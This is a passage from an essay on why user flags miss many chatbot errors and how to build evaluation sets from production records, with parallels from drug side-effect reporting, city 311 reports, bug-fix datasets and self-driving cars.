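*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) counts errors in more recent models, but not user complaints. It found at least one hallucination in 163 of 400 real conversations (41%). Most of the hallucinations conflicted with facts, and about a third conflicted with what the user had supplied. If users in these conversations expressed dissatisfaction at the WildChat rate of 9%, at least three quarters of the conversations with a hallucination would have drawn no complaint. This comparison is rough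 because the two samples contain different conversations, but it is consistent with the 2019 figures.

### How often users press the button

Feedback buttons capture much less dissatisfaction than typed messages do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Google developers rated 0.6% of turns with a thumbs up or down but expressed displeasure in their typed messages on about 7%. Human raters agreed with 85% of the negative labels in a sample of these messages.

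Users pressed the button about 200 times and typed displeasure in about 2,500 turns. If every press had been a thumbs-down on an answer that prompted typed displeasure, users would have reported at most about 8% of those answers with the button. The real figure must be lower because some presses were thumbs-up.

Members of the public used the thumbs-down button more often on BlenderBot 3. Xu and colleagues report that 2.2% of its messages received a thumbs-down and that 31% of users rated at least one message up or down. Most of the thumbs-downs were for nonsensical or off-topic messages, which are among the easiest faults to spot. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the menu of reasons combined "nonsensical" and "incorrect" into one option, so the counts can't separate gibberish from plausible falsehoods. To measure how often users catch false claims, a developer would need to give those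 claims their own option.

In a survey for *Constraining Participation* (2024), 400 of 526 chatbot users said they had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down at some point, and 152 said they had written a comment. These users may still ignore the buttons in nearly every conversation.

### The evidence for each kind of error

The table starts with the errors that people seem most likely to notice, but the order is approximate because the settings differ so much. "No rate" means that none of these studies measured one, though others may have.

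| Kind of error | Evidence that users notice it |
|---|---|
| Nonsensical or off-topic reply | Most thumbs-downs on BlenderBot 3 were for these (Xu and colleagues). No rate, because nobody counted the ones that users let pass. |
| Faulty code | Visible failures were unusually common in software development (Potts and Sudhof). No rate, and novices' feedback was accurate only about 40% of the time (*IntelliExplain*). |
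| Broken requirement that the user can check against a written brief | Noticed in 40% to 50% of faulty answers in the main experiment, and by 6 of 21 people in the pilot (Zheng and colleagues). |
| Wrong answer with a self-contradictory explanation | 30% disagreed, against 17% when the explanation was consistent (Kim and colleagues). |
| Wrong answer to a question that most people get wrong | 17% to 32% disagreed, but they disagreed with right answers about as often (Kim and colleagues). |
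| Claim that contradicts a source the user could open | Caught by 1 of 21 people in a pilot (Zheng and colleagues). |
| Answer to a slightly different question | Common among failures with no visible reaction (Potts and Sudhof). No rate, because some silent users may have noticed. |
| Missing information | Users often ask for it (*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*). No rate for omissions they never learn about. |
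| Specialist error, such as a wrong dose or a misread statute | No rate, for experts or for anyone else. |
| Bad advice whose harm appears months later | No rate. |

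## What drug safety, city services and software show about missing reports

Chatbot developers rarely know how many errors their users let pass. Doctors, city officials and software engineers have relied on complaints for much longer, and in each field somebody has compared the complaints with a count that didn't depend on them. (Language researchers use "reporting bias" for something else. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, mean that how often people write about a thing is a poor guide to how often it happens, which is a problem for programs that learn facts from text.)

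### Side effects that never reach the regulator

When a medicine harms someone, a doctor, a pharmacist or the patient can report it to a national system. These spontaneous reports are medicine's closest equivalent to user flags. Researchers can measure how many cases go unreported by looking for side effects themselves, in a hospital or a general practice, and checking how many of the cases they found were also reported to the system.

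Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, gathered 37 studies of unreported side effects from 12 countries, regardless of method. In the median study, 94% of the side effects that the researchers found had not been reported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

That range makes it hard to estimate the true total from the number of reports. If 94% of side effects go unreported, each report stands for about 17 of them. At 82% it stands for fewer than 6, and at 98% for 50. Even a developer who knew that users flag 6% of errors on average would have the same trouble estimating the number of errors on any particular topic.

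People are more likely to report serious side effects, but most still go unreported. In five of the general practice studies, the median share that went unreported was 95% for all side effects and 80% for the more serious ones, so the reporting rate was four times as high for the more serious ones (20% against 5%). In five of the hospital studies, the median share of serious side effects that went unreported was still 95%.

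Some of these reports are missing even though the problem was impossible to overlook. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a rare and often fatal drug reaction in which the skin comes off in sheets. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites a Canadian count of 674 episodes over six years, of which 4% reached the national monitoring programme. Some doctors may not have suspected that a drug was the cause.

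A Finnish survey of health professionals suggests that reporting also depends on noticing the side effect. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, 55 respondents had never reported a side effect, and 43 of them said they would have done so if they had ever recognised one. Some of them may never have encountered one, but a doctor who had seen many without recognising them would give the same answer.

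The same reaction can also have very different chances of reaching the regulator. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (2020) divides the rate at which Americans reported a reaction after a vaccine by the rate that researchers found in a separate monitoring project. This estimates the notice rate times the report rate. For anaphylaxis, a sudden and severe allergic reaction, the estimate was 13% after the ordinary influenza vaccine and 76% after the 2009 pandemic influenza vaccine. Anaphylaxis has the same symptoms whichever vaccine causes it, so the most likely explanation is that people were watching the pandemic vaccine more closely. A notice rate measured for one product or year may therefore be badly wrong for another.

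Missing reports change the mix of recorded cases as well as the total. *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* (Graeff, Wehler and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,022 voluntary reports to a German doctors' commission with 2,215 cases that trained staff had recorded in four hospital emergency departments. People aged 80 or over made up 11% of the voluntary reports and 27% of the hospital cases. Cholesterol drugs, some of them new and closely monitored, accounted for 21% of the suspected drugs in the voluntary reports but weren't in the top five in the hospital cases, where drugs acting on the nervous system were suspected more often. One possible explanation is that when an 85-year-old on seven medicines becomes confused, the family may well put it down to age.

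(Emergency departments don't see a random sample either. They miss people who never got ill enough to go, and the study required written consent from most patients.)

### Publicity, and why regulators look for signals

In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted reports of suspected side effects. They found 6 a month before any press coverage and about 79 a month during four months of television stories about patients who blamed the new version for their symptoms. Monthly reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24, while reports of dizziness, which the stories had not mentioned, rose from 0.2 to 7.

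MacKrill and colleagues attribute much of the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. Publicity can therefore change how many symptoms people have as well as how many they report. For chatbots, the effect on reporting is the relevant one. A news story about invented court cases could lead thousands of users to check their citations, and flags about citations would rise even if the model invented no more of them than before.

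The FDA, the US drug regulator, says the incidence of a side effect can't be calculated from the reports it receives, partly because of publicity and the drug's time on the market. It also doesn't receive a report for every side effect, can't be certain that the drug caused the ones reported, and sometimes receives duplicate reports.

Regulators instead use the reports to look for signals, which are combinations of drug and reaction that deserve investigation. A common tool is the reporting odds ratio. Suppose a regulator has 20 reports of liver failure and 180 of other problems for drug A, and 10 reports of liver failure and 990 of other problems for drug B. The ratio is (20 ÷ 180) ÷ (10 ÷ 990) = 11, so the odds that a report is about liver failure are 11 times as high for drug A as for drug B.

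The ratio is useful because some reporting habits cancel out. If people taking drug A are twice as likely to report any problem, A's numbers become 40 and 360, and the ratio is still 11. It also stays at 11 if people taking either drug report liver failure five times as readily as other problems. The ratio is distorted when something changes reporting of only one problem with one drug, such as a television story about liver failure on drug A. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in children and adolescents, lists this kind of attention as a limitation and notes that the ratio reflects only how overrepresented a problem is in the reports.

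A chatbot developer could do the same with topics and kinds of error. If invented citations were unusually common among the flags on legal answers, the developer would have a reason to audit legal citations, but couldn't tell from the flags how many were invented.

### What repeat reports reveal about city streets

New Yorkers can report rats, potholes and fallen trees through 311, a city service that receives over three million reports a year. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems, or its residents may not bother to report them. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023) point out in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* that, without further assumptions, nobody can tell an unreported event from one that never happened.

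Cities can find unreported problems by sending inspectors. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) compared 9.6 million New York reports with about a million inspections, excluding inspections that seemed to be responses to complaints. Where conditions were equally bad, neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported more. The paper also cites Casey, Wilson and Yokum, who found that residents' reports about rodents in Washington, D.C. didn't accurately predict what inspectors would find. But only 5 of the 139 types of problem in the New York data had inspection ratings.

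Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to do without the inspectors' count. They use the fact that several people often report the same fallen tree:

1. A tree comes down at a time that nobody records. Passers-by then report it at random moments, at some average rate per day, which is the unknown.
2. The first report proves that the fallen tree exists. The researchers start the clock there and leave that report out of the count.
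3. They count any further reports until the city inspects the tree or a fixed period runs out (100 days in one of the main analyses).
4. They add up the further reports for all incidents of the same type and divide by the total number of days on the clock.

A city can use repeat reports to estimate how many fallen branches are never reported. Suppose it tracks ten branches for 20 days each after their first report and receives 8 further reports in total. The rate is 8 ÷ 200 = 0.04 reports per branch per day, so the average wait for a first report is 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25 days. If a branch of this type normally disappears after 30 days, the chance that nobody ever reports it is e^(−0.04 × 30), or about 30%.

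The first report of each incident has to be left out of the count because every incident in the records has one, however rarely people report that type. Including the ten first reports would raise the estimate to 0.09 a day.

Liu and colleagues applied a more elaborate version to New York's street trees, accounting for the type of problem, the level of risk and the location. People reported hazards at about 3.3 times the rate at which they reported illegal tree damage. In Manhattan, the estimated average wait for a first report was 2.2 days for a high-risk hazard and 111 days for a lower-risk problem with roots, sewers or pavements. City inspectors pointed out that root problems are often underground, where most residents can't see them. In Queens, both waits were about twice as long. At the level of small neighbourhoods, the reporting rate in downtown Manhattan was three times that in Queens.

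Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit the city on 4 August 2020, provided a check on these estimates because the time of damage was roughly known for trees that fell in the storm. Across 30 groups of incidents sorted by estimated wait, the correlation between estimated and actual waits was 0.88. For individual incidents it was only 0.20, so the estimates are fairly informative about kinds of incident but of little use for any one tree.

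### Could duplicate flags work the same way?

A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader and so gets at most one report, whereas hundreds of people can see and report a fallen tree in the street. Even with trees, the model in the New York study treated about 66% of incidents as ones that could never get a second report, such as a personal request for pruning.

The method might still work if the "incident" is a false belief that the model repeats to many people, rather than a single answer. Suppose a model keeps giving the same wrong birthplace for a composer. After the first flag, the developer searches the logs and finds that 400 more users received the same claim, of whom 2 flagged it. That gives a rate of 0.5%, which estimates notice rate times report rate for this error. Counting readers is better than counting days here, because a popular composer's birthplace comes up more often.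 (Liu and colleagues suggest software bug reports as another use for their method, and this is not so different.)

The developer would have to recognise the same falsehood in different wordings, and users would have to flag it independently, which they wouldn't do if it had spread on social media. These problems seem solvable, but I think a mixture of easy and hard errors is a worse one.

Suppose there are 200 false beliefs, each of which reaches 1,000 users. For half of them, one reader in 100 sends a flag, and for the other half, one in 10,000. Practically all of the first hundred will get at least one flag, but only about 10 of the second hundred will. The developer therefore sees about 110 errors, nearly all of them easy to spot, and estimates from repeat flags that about 0.95% of readers flag any given error. At that rate, almost every error shown to 1,000 readers would be flagged at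 least once, so the developer would conclude that the list was complete, even though about 90 of the 200 are missing. Sorting errors by type helps only if the errors within each type are about equally easy to notice, and it can't reveal a type that nobody notices, because that type gets no flags.

Errors that occur only once are also out of reach. A mistake in code for one person's project will probably never come up again in the same form. (Comparing what two independent checkers find is a related approach, and it doesn't need the error to recur.)

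### Bugs that drop out after someone fixes them

Software records can be biased even when people have noticed a bug, reported it and fixed it. Programmers often, but not always, mark a fix with a note such as "Fixes bug #123", and researchers use these notes to work out which parts of a program tend to go wrong. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009) compared the bugs whose fixes had such notes with all the fixed bugs on record in several projects, and found that the bugs with notes were not a representative sample.

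*A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (Nguyen, Adams and Hassan, 2010) found biases even in a commercial project with strict rules about linking, so careless record-keeping may not be the whole explanation. For a flagged set, the corresponding loss is in the keep rate, and a developer can measure it fairly easily by comparing the flags that went into the set with the ones that didn't.

How much the bias matters depends on what the data are for. *The impact of bias in bug-fix datasets for defects prediction* (2012), a researcher's blog post about preliminary results, suggests that the bias is negligible for predicting defects, at least under some conditions. That's plausible, since the missing fixes may be in the same bug-prone files as the recorded ones. That overlap wouldn't help in estimating what share of bugs were severe.

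### The case for fixing what people complain about

An analysis published in 1984 by Edward Adams of IBM supports a less worrying view of missing reports. Adams studied preventive service, which means installing fixes for known defects before they cause a customer trouble. These fixes can introduce new errors. Adams modelled each defect as causing problems at random, at its own rate, as the program ran. Most of the benefit came from removing a small number of high-rate defects, which turned up early in the life of the code. Once a program had seen hundreds of months of use, the typical customer would do better to leave most newly found defects alone until they caused a problem.

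An invented example shows why this favours complaints. Suppose a program has 1,000 defects. Twenty of them each cause 50 problems a year across all customers, and the other 980 each cause one problem every ten years. The twenty cause 1,000 problems a year and the rest cause 98, so 2% of the defects cause 91% of the problems. If customers report only one problem in ten, each of the twenty still produces about five reports a year, and the developer will almost certainly hear about all of them. With under-reporting on the scale that Hazell and Shakir found, the developer would still learn of these defects, but more slowly.

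If chatbots are like this, a developer who works through user flags will remove most of the harm users feel without spending effort on faults that hardly anyone meets. An audit sample that weighted every error equally could be a worse guide to what to fix first. This is a good argument, and it holds even if the flags aren't representative.

Users can flag a harm only if they notice it. Suppose that each month a chatbot garbles the layout of 10,000 answers, wasting a minute of the user's time with each one, and gives 50 people bad pension advice. Each of those 50 people loses £3,000 and never traces the loss back to the chatbot. If a user's time is worth £20 an hour, the garbled layouts cost about £3,300 and the pension advice costs £150,000. All the flags will be about layout, so fixing it would end the complaints but remove only about 2% of the harm.

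The harm can also fall on someone other than the user. An employee may paste a chatbot's wrong figure into a report and never learn that it was wrong, and a colleague who acts on the figure doesn't know it came from a chatbot, so neither is in a position to flag the response.

Language models also differ from the software in Adams's setting, where a programmer can usually repair one defect without changing the rest of the program. A language model has no separate part for each wrong answer, so training it on flagged cases may improve or damage other answers, and developers can't tell which from the flags alone.

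### What carries over to AI answers

Chatbot users are probably no better at reporting failures than doctors are at reporting side effects. German doctors, unlike chatbot users, have a professional duty to report, though Graeff and colleagues cite a survey in which only 43% of general practitioners knew this. There is also little reason to expect a stable ratio of flags to errors, because the corresponding ratio for side-effect reports differed so much between two influenza vaccines.

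Chatbot developers can check the answers nobody complained about, an advantage that regulators and cities lack. The FDA's reports don't come with a reliable count of how many people took each drug, and city staff don't know about a fallen tree until somebody calls or an inspector goes out. A chatbot developer can draw an audit sample from its logs at any time, within the limits of its privacy rules. But if staff audit mainly the topics that users have flagged, the audit will have the same gaps as the flags.

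However, errors in a chat are harder to recognise than the side effects of a drug. A patient with a serious side effect may well see a doctor who can identify it, even if the patient never suspected the drug. Someone who leaves a chat with the wrong date for a treaty has no reason to see anyone about it. The auditor usually has only the text of the conversation, and has to know or find out that the date is wrong.

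## Building the set from production records

Once flags come in, the developer has to decide which ones to believe, which to merge and what a new model must do to pass. Most of these decisions change the mix of errors in the set. Published advice on making them comes mainly from practitioners' experience rather than experiments. The most detailed is Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals*, which draws on questions from more than 5,000 engineers and product managers they have taught. They call their answers "sharp opinions about what works in most cases".

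### Collecting flags with their context

The prompt and the answer are usually not enough to reproduce an error, so the developer should keep the *trace*, the full record of a session, including earlier messages, retrieved documents and any tools the model used. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a model that judges whether a string in code is a real password or key. The model sometimes assessed the wrong string because a nearby one had a more suspicious name. GitHub caught this because its test cases kept the distracting code.

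Some errors come from the product around the model. In March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding assistant, Claude Code, to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn too, so the model became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes this and two other faults. Neither internal use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems at first, and Anthropic says user reports allowed it to find them. But a test case containing only the user's last message would have missed the deletion bug, because a fresh session doesn't trigger it.

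The amount of context kept in each record affects which kinds of errors end up in the set. Short records lose the errors that build up over a long conversation or depend on a document. Removing personal details can have the same effect, since a complaint that the model misread a contract is useless without the contract. Husain and Shankar recommend checking that any edits preserve the behaviour under test. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) describes a fuller approach at the video-editing company Descript, which replays real user projects after each model change and gets results in under six hours.

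### Checking that the flagged answer was wrong

A user's action can mean several things. A programmer may dismiss a GitHub alert about a leaked key because the alert was false, or because they had replaced the key, accepted the risk or just wanted to get on with their work. Langfuse, which sells tools for logging and testing AI products, warns in its guide *Turn user feedback on AI responses into evaluation datasets* that some thumbs-downs are about slowness or tone, and recommends reading a sample before adding any to a test set.

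A complaint can also be fair but apply only to the person who made it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They used a model to classify negative feedback from real conversations, and it classified 47.9% as feedback that would improve the answer for anyone asking the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of 165 sampled classifications. By this estimate, a developer who wants a set of general errors would discard about half the feedback before checking whether the users were right.

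Dropping the flags that only a specialist can check, like the earlier one about a misread statute, lowers the hidden share. GitHub suggests letting a model handle the clear, low-risk cases and sending people the uncertain, disputed or high-impact ones. People should also check a sample of the cases the model classified as clear, because a model that has learned something false may reject the user's complaint with high confidence.

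### Removing near-duplicates

Merging similar flags can change the mix of errors more than anything the checkers do. In the earlier example, the curator drops half of the flags on hidden errors, leaving 50 of them and 300 flags on noticeable errors, so hidden errors are 14% of the set. Suppose the 300 flags come from 60 faults, each flagged five times, while the 50 hidden errors are all different. Keeping one flag per fault leaves 60 noticeable errors and 50 hidden ones, which raises the hidden share to 45% even though the model and its users haven't changed.

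Neither figure is the share of hidden errors in real use, which was 80% in that example. The full set weights each fault by its number of complaints, while the merged set gives a fault that hit thousands of people the same weight as one that hit a single person. A developer can keep one prompt per fault, record how many flags it had, and report results either way.

Whoever builds the set also has to decide what counts as a duplicate. Two prompts asking where the same composer was born are nearly identical. Prompts that drew wrong birthplaces for different composers may expose the same weakness, but keeping both helps show whether a fix works for more than one name.

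### Writing the pass criterion

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends turning user-reported failures into test cases, and says that a good test is one where two experts would independently reach the same verdict. It also recommends writing a reference solution to prove that the task is possible. For a flagged prompt, this should be the answer an expert would have given. (Langfuse warns against accidentally copying in the answer the user disliked, which is easily done when a tool fills in the form.)

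Bad grading criteria can affect scores more than real differences between models do. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when it expected 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed such problems and ran the model in a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. When a frontier model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic considers the task more likely to be broken than too hard. Such tasks are worth inspecting, but deleting them all automatically would also remove any valid tasks that every current model fails.

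The two-expert rule favours errors that can be checked against a definite answer. A wrong date passes easily, but a summary that misleads by omission may fail if the experts disagree about whether the omission matters.

A flagged set can also be one-sided. When Anthropic tested whether Claude searched the web at the right times, it included questions that needed a search, such as the weather, and questions that didn't, such as who founded Apple. Testing only the first group could have produced a model that searches for almost everything. Similarly, if the source model said something false on every prompt in a flagged set, a new model can do well by refusing or hedging. Adding some prompts that the source model answered correctly and firmly would expose this.

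Husain and Shankar recommend automatic graders that give pass-or-fail verdicts, with a separate grader for each type of failure. They suggest checking each grader against 100 to 200 expert-labelled examples to measure how many failures it catches and how many good answers it passes.

### Labelling the error and how noticeable it is

In Husain and Shankar's error analysis, an expert reads at least 30 traces and writes free-form notes on whatever went wrong, without starting from a list of categories. The expert then groups the notes into types of failure and counts them. After that, an AI agent can search for similar cases, which the expert accepts or rejects, until new traces show no new types. Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 traces, and they don't use the agent for the first 30 because its suggestions could bias the expert.

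One suggestion for reviewers who are starting out is to note only the first failure in each trace, since later ones often follow from it. This saves time but would undercount hidden errors that come after obvious ones. Stopping when no new types of failure appear can also miss rare ones. A type of failure that occurs in 1% of traces has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100.

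Each flagged error needs a separate label for how noticeable it is. Every error in a flagged set was noticeable to somebody, so the label should separate the errors most users would catch from those that needed an unusually alert or expert user. In one experiment, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model rate each error as low, medium or high according to how hard a general reader would find it to spot. A developer could do the same with flagged errors. A better but slower test would be to show the source model's answer to several people like the original user, without telling them that it contains an error.

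### Recording the source, splitting the set and refreshing it

Each case should include the name of its source model, the date, the product's instructions to the model and any settings that affected the answer. Without this information, a developer may not realise which model's weaknesses the set contains. If one model served users for a year and its successor for a month, most of the flags may be about faults that the successor does not have.

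The developer should set aside the test cases before anyone trains a model on the flags. A model trained on a corrected answer may pass the test by reproducing that answer. Near-duplicates have to stay on the same side of the split, because a model trained on a question about a composer's birthplace may pass a reworded version in the same way. If the developer trains on the flags that were easiest to correct, the test set will have too many that were hard to correct. Randomly assigning each group of near-duplicates to training or testing avoids this imbalance on average.

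Looking at test results repeatedly also causes trouble, even if no model is trained on them. Husain and Shankar split the examples for an automatic grader into 10–20% to teach it, 40–45% to refine it and 40–45% for one final check, because each decision based on an example leaks information from it into the grader. Information from the flagged set leaks in the same way into a model that developers keep adjusting until it does better on that set.

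Evaluation sets become outdated as users and products change. Husain and Shankar typically see review cycles of two to four weeks, and they suggest reading at least 100 new traces in each cycle. They would retire tests that always pass or run them less often, especially if the tests are expensive. Anthropic moves tasks with high pass rates into a separate suite that checks whether old faults have returned.

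Retiring solved cases keeps the set difficult but makes scores hard to compare over time. A developer who replaces every solved case with a new failure could report the same error rate every year even as the model improves. Keeping a frozen version alongside the refreshed one solves this problem, and Langfuse's software saves a dated version after every change.

### What users know that a model judge doesn't

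Developers would need user flags less if a strong model could find the same errors by reading the logs. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that a model's answers scored better when it regenerated them from scratch than when it used the user's feedback, which suggested that the feedback was too noisy to help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that the scoring was the problem.

Researchers took 500 hard prompts, such as coding, maths and logic problems, with answers from OpenAI's o3 that they assumed were correct. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer by swapping a cause with its effect, removing a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a piece of logic. It also wrote a short complaint like one a user might type. Two models then tried to improve the 2,000 faulty answers, with and without the complaint, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether the planted error was gone.

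The larger model, also Gemini 3 Flash, fixed 86.3% of the errors without a complaint and 95.6% with one that explained how to fix the error. For the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 42.7% to 77.9% according to the paper's text, but from 49.2% to 80.8% according to its tables. Complaints that only pointed out the problem raised the fix rate by about 6 to 17 percentage points, and those that said little more than "Wrong" raised it by 3 to 10, so a typed correction is much more useful than a thumbs-down.

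Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 examples of real feedback. The rate of fixing the issue rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of two rewrites was better, without showing it the complaint. They looked at cases where only the rewrite made with feedback had fixed the issue, so a good judge should have preferred it. On the planted errors, Gemini preferred it 55% of the time for the larger model's rewrites and 81% for the smaller model's. In real conversations, the figures were only 34% and 54%. They attribute this partly to a preference for polished style.

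Models also seemed to have trouble judging the errors they had trouble fixing. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's rewrites, it chose correctly 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix unaided and 72.2% of the time on errors it could fix only with feedback. This is a problem for a developer who uses one model to look for faults in a similar one. The user's complaint, or an expert's correction based on it, belongs in the grader's instructions. A grader with web access, like OpenAI's, might do better than this judge, at least on facts it can look up.

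The results from real conversations are much less reliable than those from planted errors. When human annotators checked whether an issue had been fixed, their agreement with Gemini was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real ones, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 34% and 54% figures depend on Gemini's verdicts about which rewrites fixed the issue, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be Gemini's mistakes.

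Part of the gain from feedback also comes from the test's design. The models that saw a complaint were told what the checker would look for, and nobody confirmed that the users in the real conversations were right. The judge's failures on planted errors are better evidence that users can supply information a model lacks. But every error in that experiment came with a complaint, including errors that hardly any real user would spot, so it doesn't show that users flag the errors that matter.

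### Finding failures without a flag

Developers can also search production records for failures that nobody reported. Each way of finding failures has its own blind spot.

| Channel | Useful for | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit flags | Problems the developer didn't anticipate | Errors that users don't notice or don't report |
| Rephrased questions and abandoned sessions | Dissatisfied users who never press a button | Users who accept a wrong answer and carry on as normal |
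| Model judges | Checking far more conversations than people could read | Errors the judge doesn't recognise, which may be the ones the model makes |
| Rule-based triggers | Known faults with a clear signature, such as a dead link | Anything nobody thought to write a rule for |
| Reading random transcripts | Unexpected failures, whether or not anyone reacted | Rare failures, and errors beyond the reader's knowledge |

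Random transcripts can also serve as an audit sample for estimating error rates. Husain and Shankar advise keeping some in every batch so that the developer might find failures that no existing signal detects.

Rephrasing and leaving are ambiguous signals, so a developer who treats every abandoned chat as a failure will send many good answers to review. Researchers who study driver-assistance systems have a similar problem when the system switches off. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that a switch-off can follow an action by the driver, a cancellation or an exit by the system itself, and that the timing of the driver's input doesn't always show which one occurred.

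Which failures a model judge finds depends heavily on whether it reads every conversation or only those a search tool finds. *OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) compared the two approaches on 507,729 WildChat conversations from 2025. A small model read all of them and flagged 2.9% as containing errors. Stronger models helped sort these into types and write 40 search queries, each describing a kind of failure, such as a model breaking a formatting instruction several turns after receiving it and never correcting itself.

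The best search system scored about 0.11 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well it placed the right conversations in its top ten results. GPT-5.2 scored 0.43 when it ranked about 300 candidates that included the right ones. Search tools do poorly because a failed conversation rarely contains words that describe the failure. A developer who searches the logs for more examples of a known fault will therefore miss most of them, and may wrongly conclude that the fault is rare.

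Reading every conversation doesn't settle how common failures are either. Potts and Sudhof's labeller found failures in 18% of WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, six times the rate here. Chatbots had improved in between, but the teams also used different labellers and definitions of failure. AI models also produced the answer key for the search test, so it leaves out any errors those models couldn't recognise.

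### Lessons from self-driving cars

Companies that build self-driving cars have used most of these channels. According to the AI newsletter Dynamically Typed, Tesla's cars were running 221 hand-written triggers in 2021. Each was designed to detect a kind of situation that an engineer had thought of in advance and that engineers might want as training data.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, relies more on a model judge. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a "Critic" that reviews driving logs, flags poor driving and helps build evaluation sets automatically. The Critic and the driving system derive from the same underlying model. Waymo presents this as a strength because improving that model can help both. It could also mean that both misread the same situations, as the language models in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment seemed to.

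Waymo, which uses feedback from riders and communities, argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that human supervision is no substitute for driverless experience, because people may "unconsciously smooth over" unfamiliar situations. Waymo sells driverless rides, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the point is reasonable. A supervisor who brakes early prevents the mistake that engineers needed to see. Experienced chatbot users do something similar when they word a question to avoid a known weakness.

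In Austin, Texas, cameras that Waymo didn't control recorded its cars illegally passing school buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars* reports that the school district reviewed footage from its buses only after an incident in Atlanta prompted a federal inquiry. The district found 20 cases going back to August 2025. In a letter published by the road-safety regulator NHTSA, the district says that five violations came after Waymo assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place.

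In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, according to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents. The violations continued, and Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 by late January. The Critic may have flagged some of these cases too, so they don't prove that it missed them. But the footage let the district check the fix without relying on Waymo's records. The cameras recorded every car that passed a stopped bus, whether or not anyone on board had complained.

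Anthropic compares using several methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice catches failures that slip through the holes in another. This works only when the methods miss different failures. If a chatbot misreads an obscure tax rule, the user may believe the answer, a judge built on a similar model may share the misreading, no trigger will fire, and an engineer who reads the transcript in a random sample will probably see nothing wrong. The developer would need to give that transcript to a tax specialist to catch the error.

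## Choosing further answers to check

A tax specialist can read only so many transcripts, so the developer has to choose which to send. Most randomly chosen answers will be fine. Sending the answers that look most likely to be wrong turns up more errors per hour of the specialist's time, but their error rate will be higher than that of ordinary answers. The developer can correct for this if it knows each answer's chance of selection, which it doesn't know for answers flagged by users.

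### How a program can stay wrong forever

In *active learning*, a program learning to sort examples into classes picks which examples people should label. A typical program starts with a few random examples and draws a provisional boundary between the classes. It then selects the examples closest to the boundary, where its classifications are least certain. This can greatly reduce the labelling needed, but the labelled examples soon stop resembling the data as a whole.

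Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example in which the program never recovers. The data lie along a line in four groups, from left to right:

- 45% of the examples, all negative
- 5%, all positive
- 5%, negative in the left half and positive in the right half
- 45%, all positive

The program has to pick one cut-off and label everything to its right positive. The best cut-off is between the first two groups, where the program mislabels only the negative half of the third group, an error rate of 2.5%.

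If the program starts with five random examples, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of them comes from the two small groups. In that case, its first cut-off falls somewhere in the third group. The program only requests labels for examples near the cut-off, so it keeps choosing from the third group, and the cut-off gradually settles in the middle of that group. It never chooses examples from the second group, because it already classifies them as negative with high confidence. All of those classifications are wrong, so its error rate is 5%, twice the best possible, however many labels it gets.

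To fix this, Dasgupta and Hsu first sort the examples into clusters, then draw at random within each cluster. Random draws from the left-hand side will eventually include examples from the second group. The program samples less from a cluster only once random draws suggest that nearly all its examples have the same label.

A developer who audits mainly the topics that users flag can get stuck in the same way.

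### Weighting each check

When the developer knows each answer's chance of selection, it can use *inverse-probability weighting*, which weights each checked answer by one divided by that chance. An answer with a 1 in 90 chance then counts as 90 answers.

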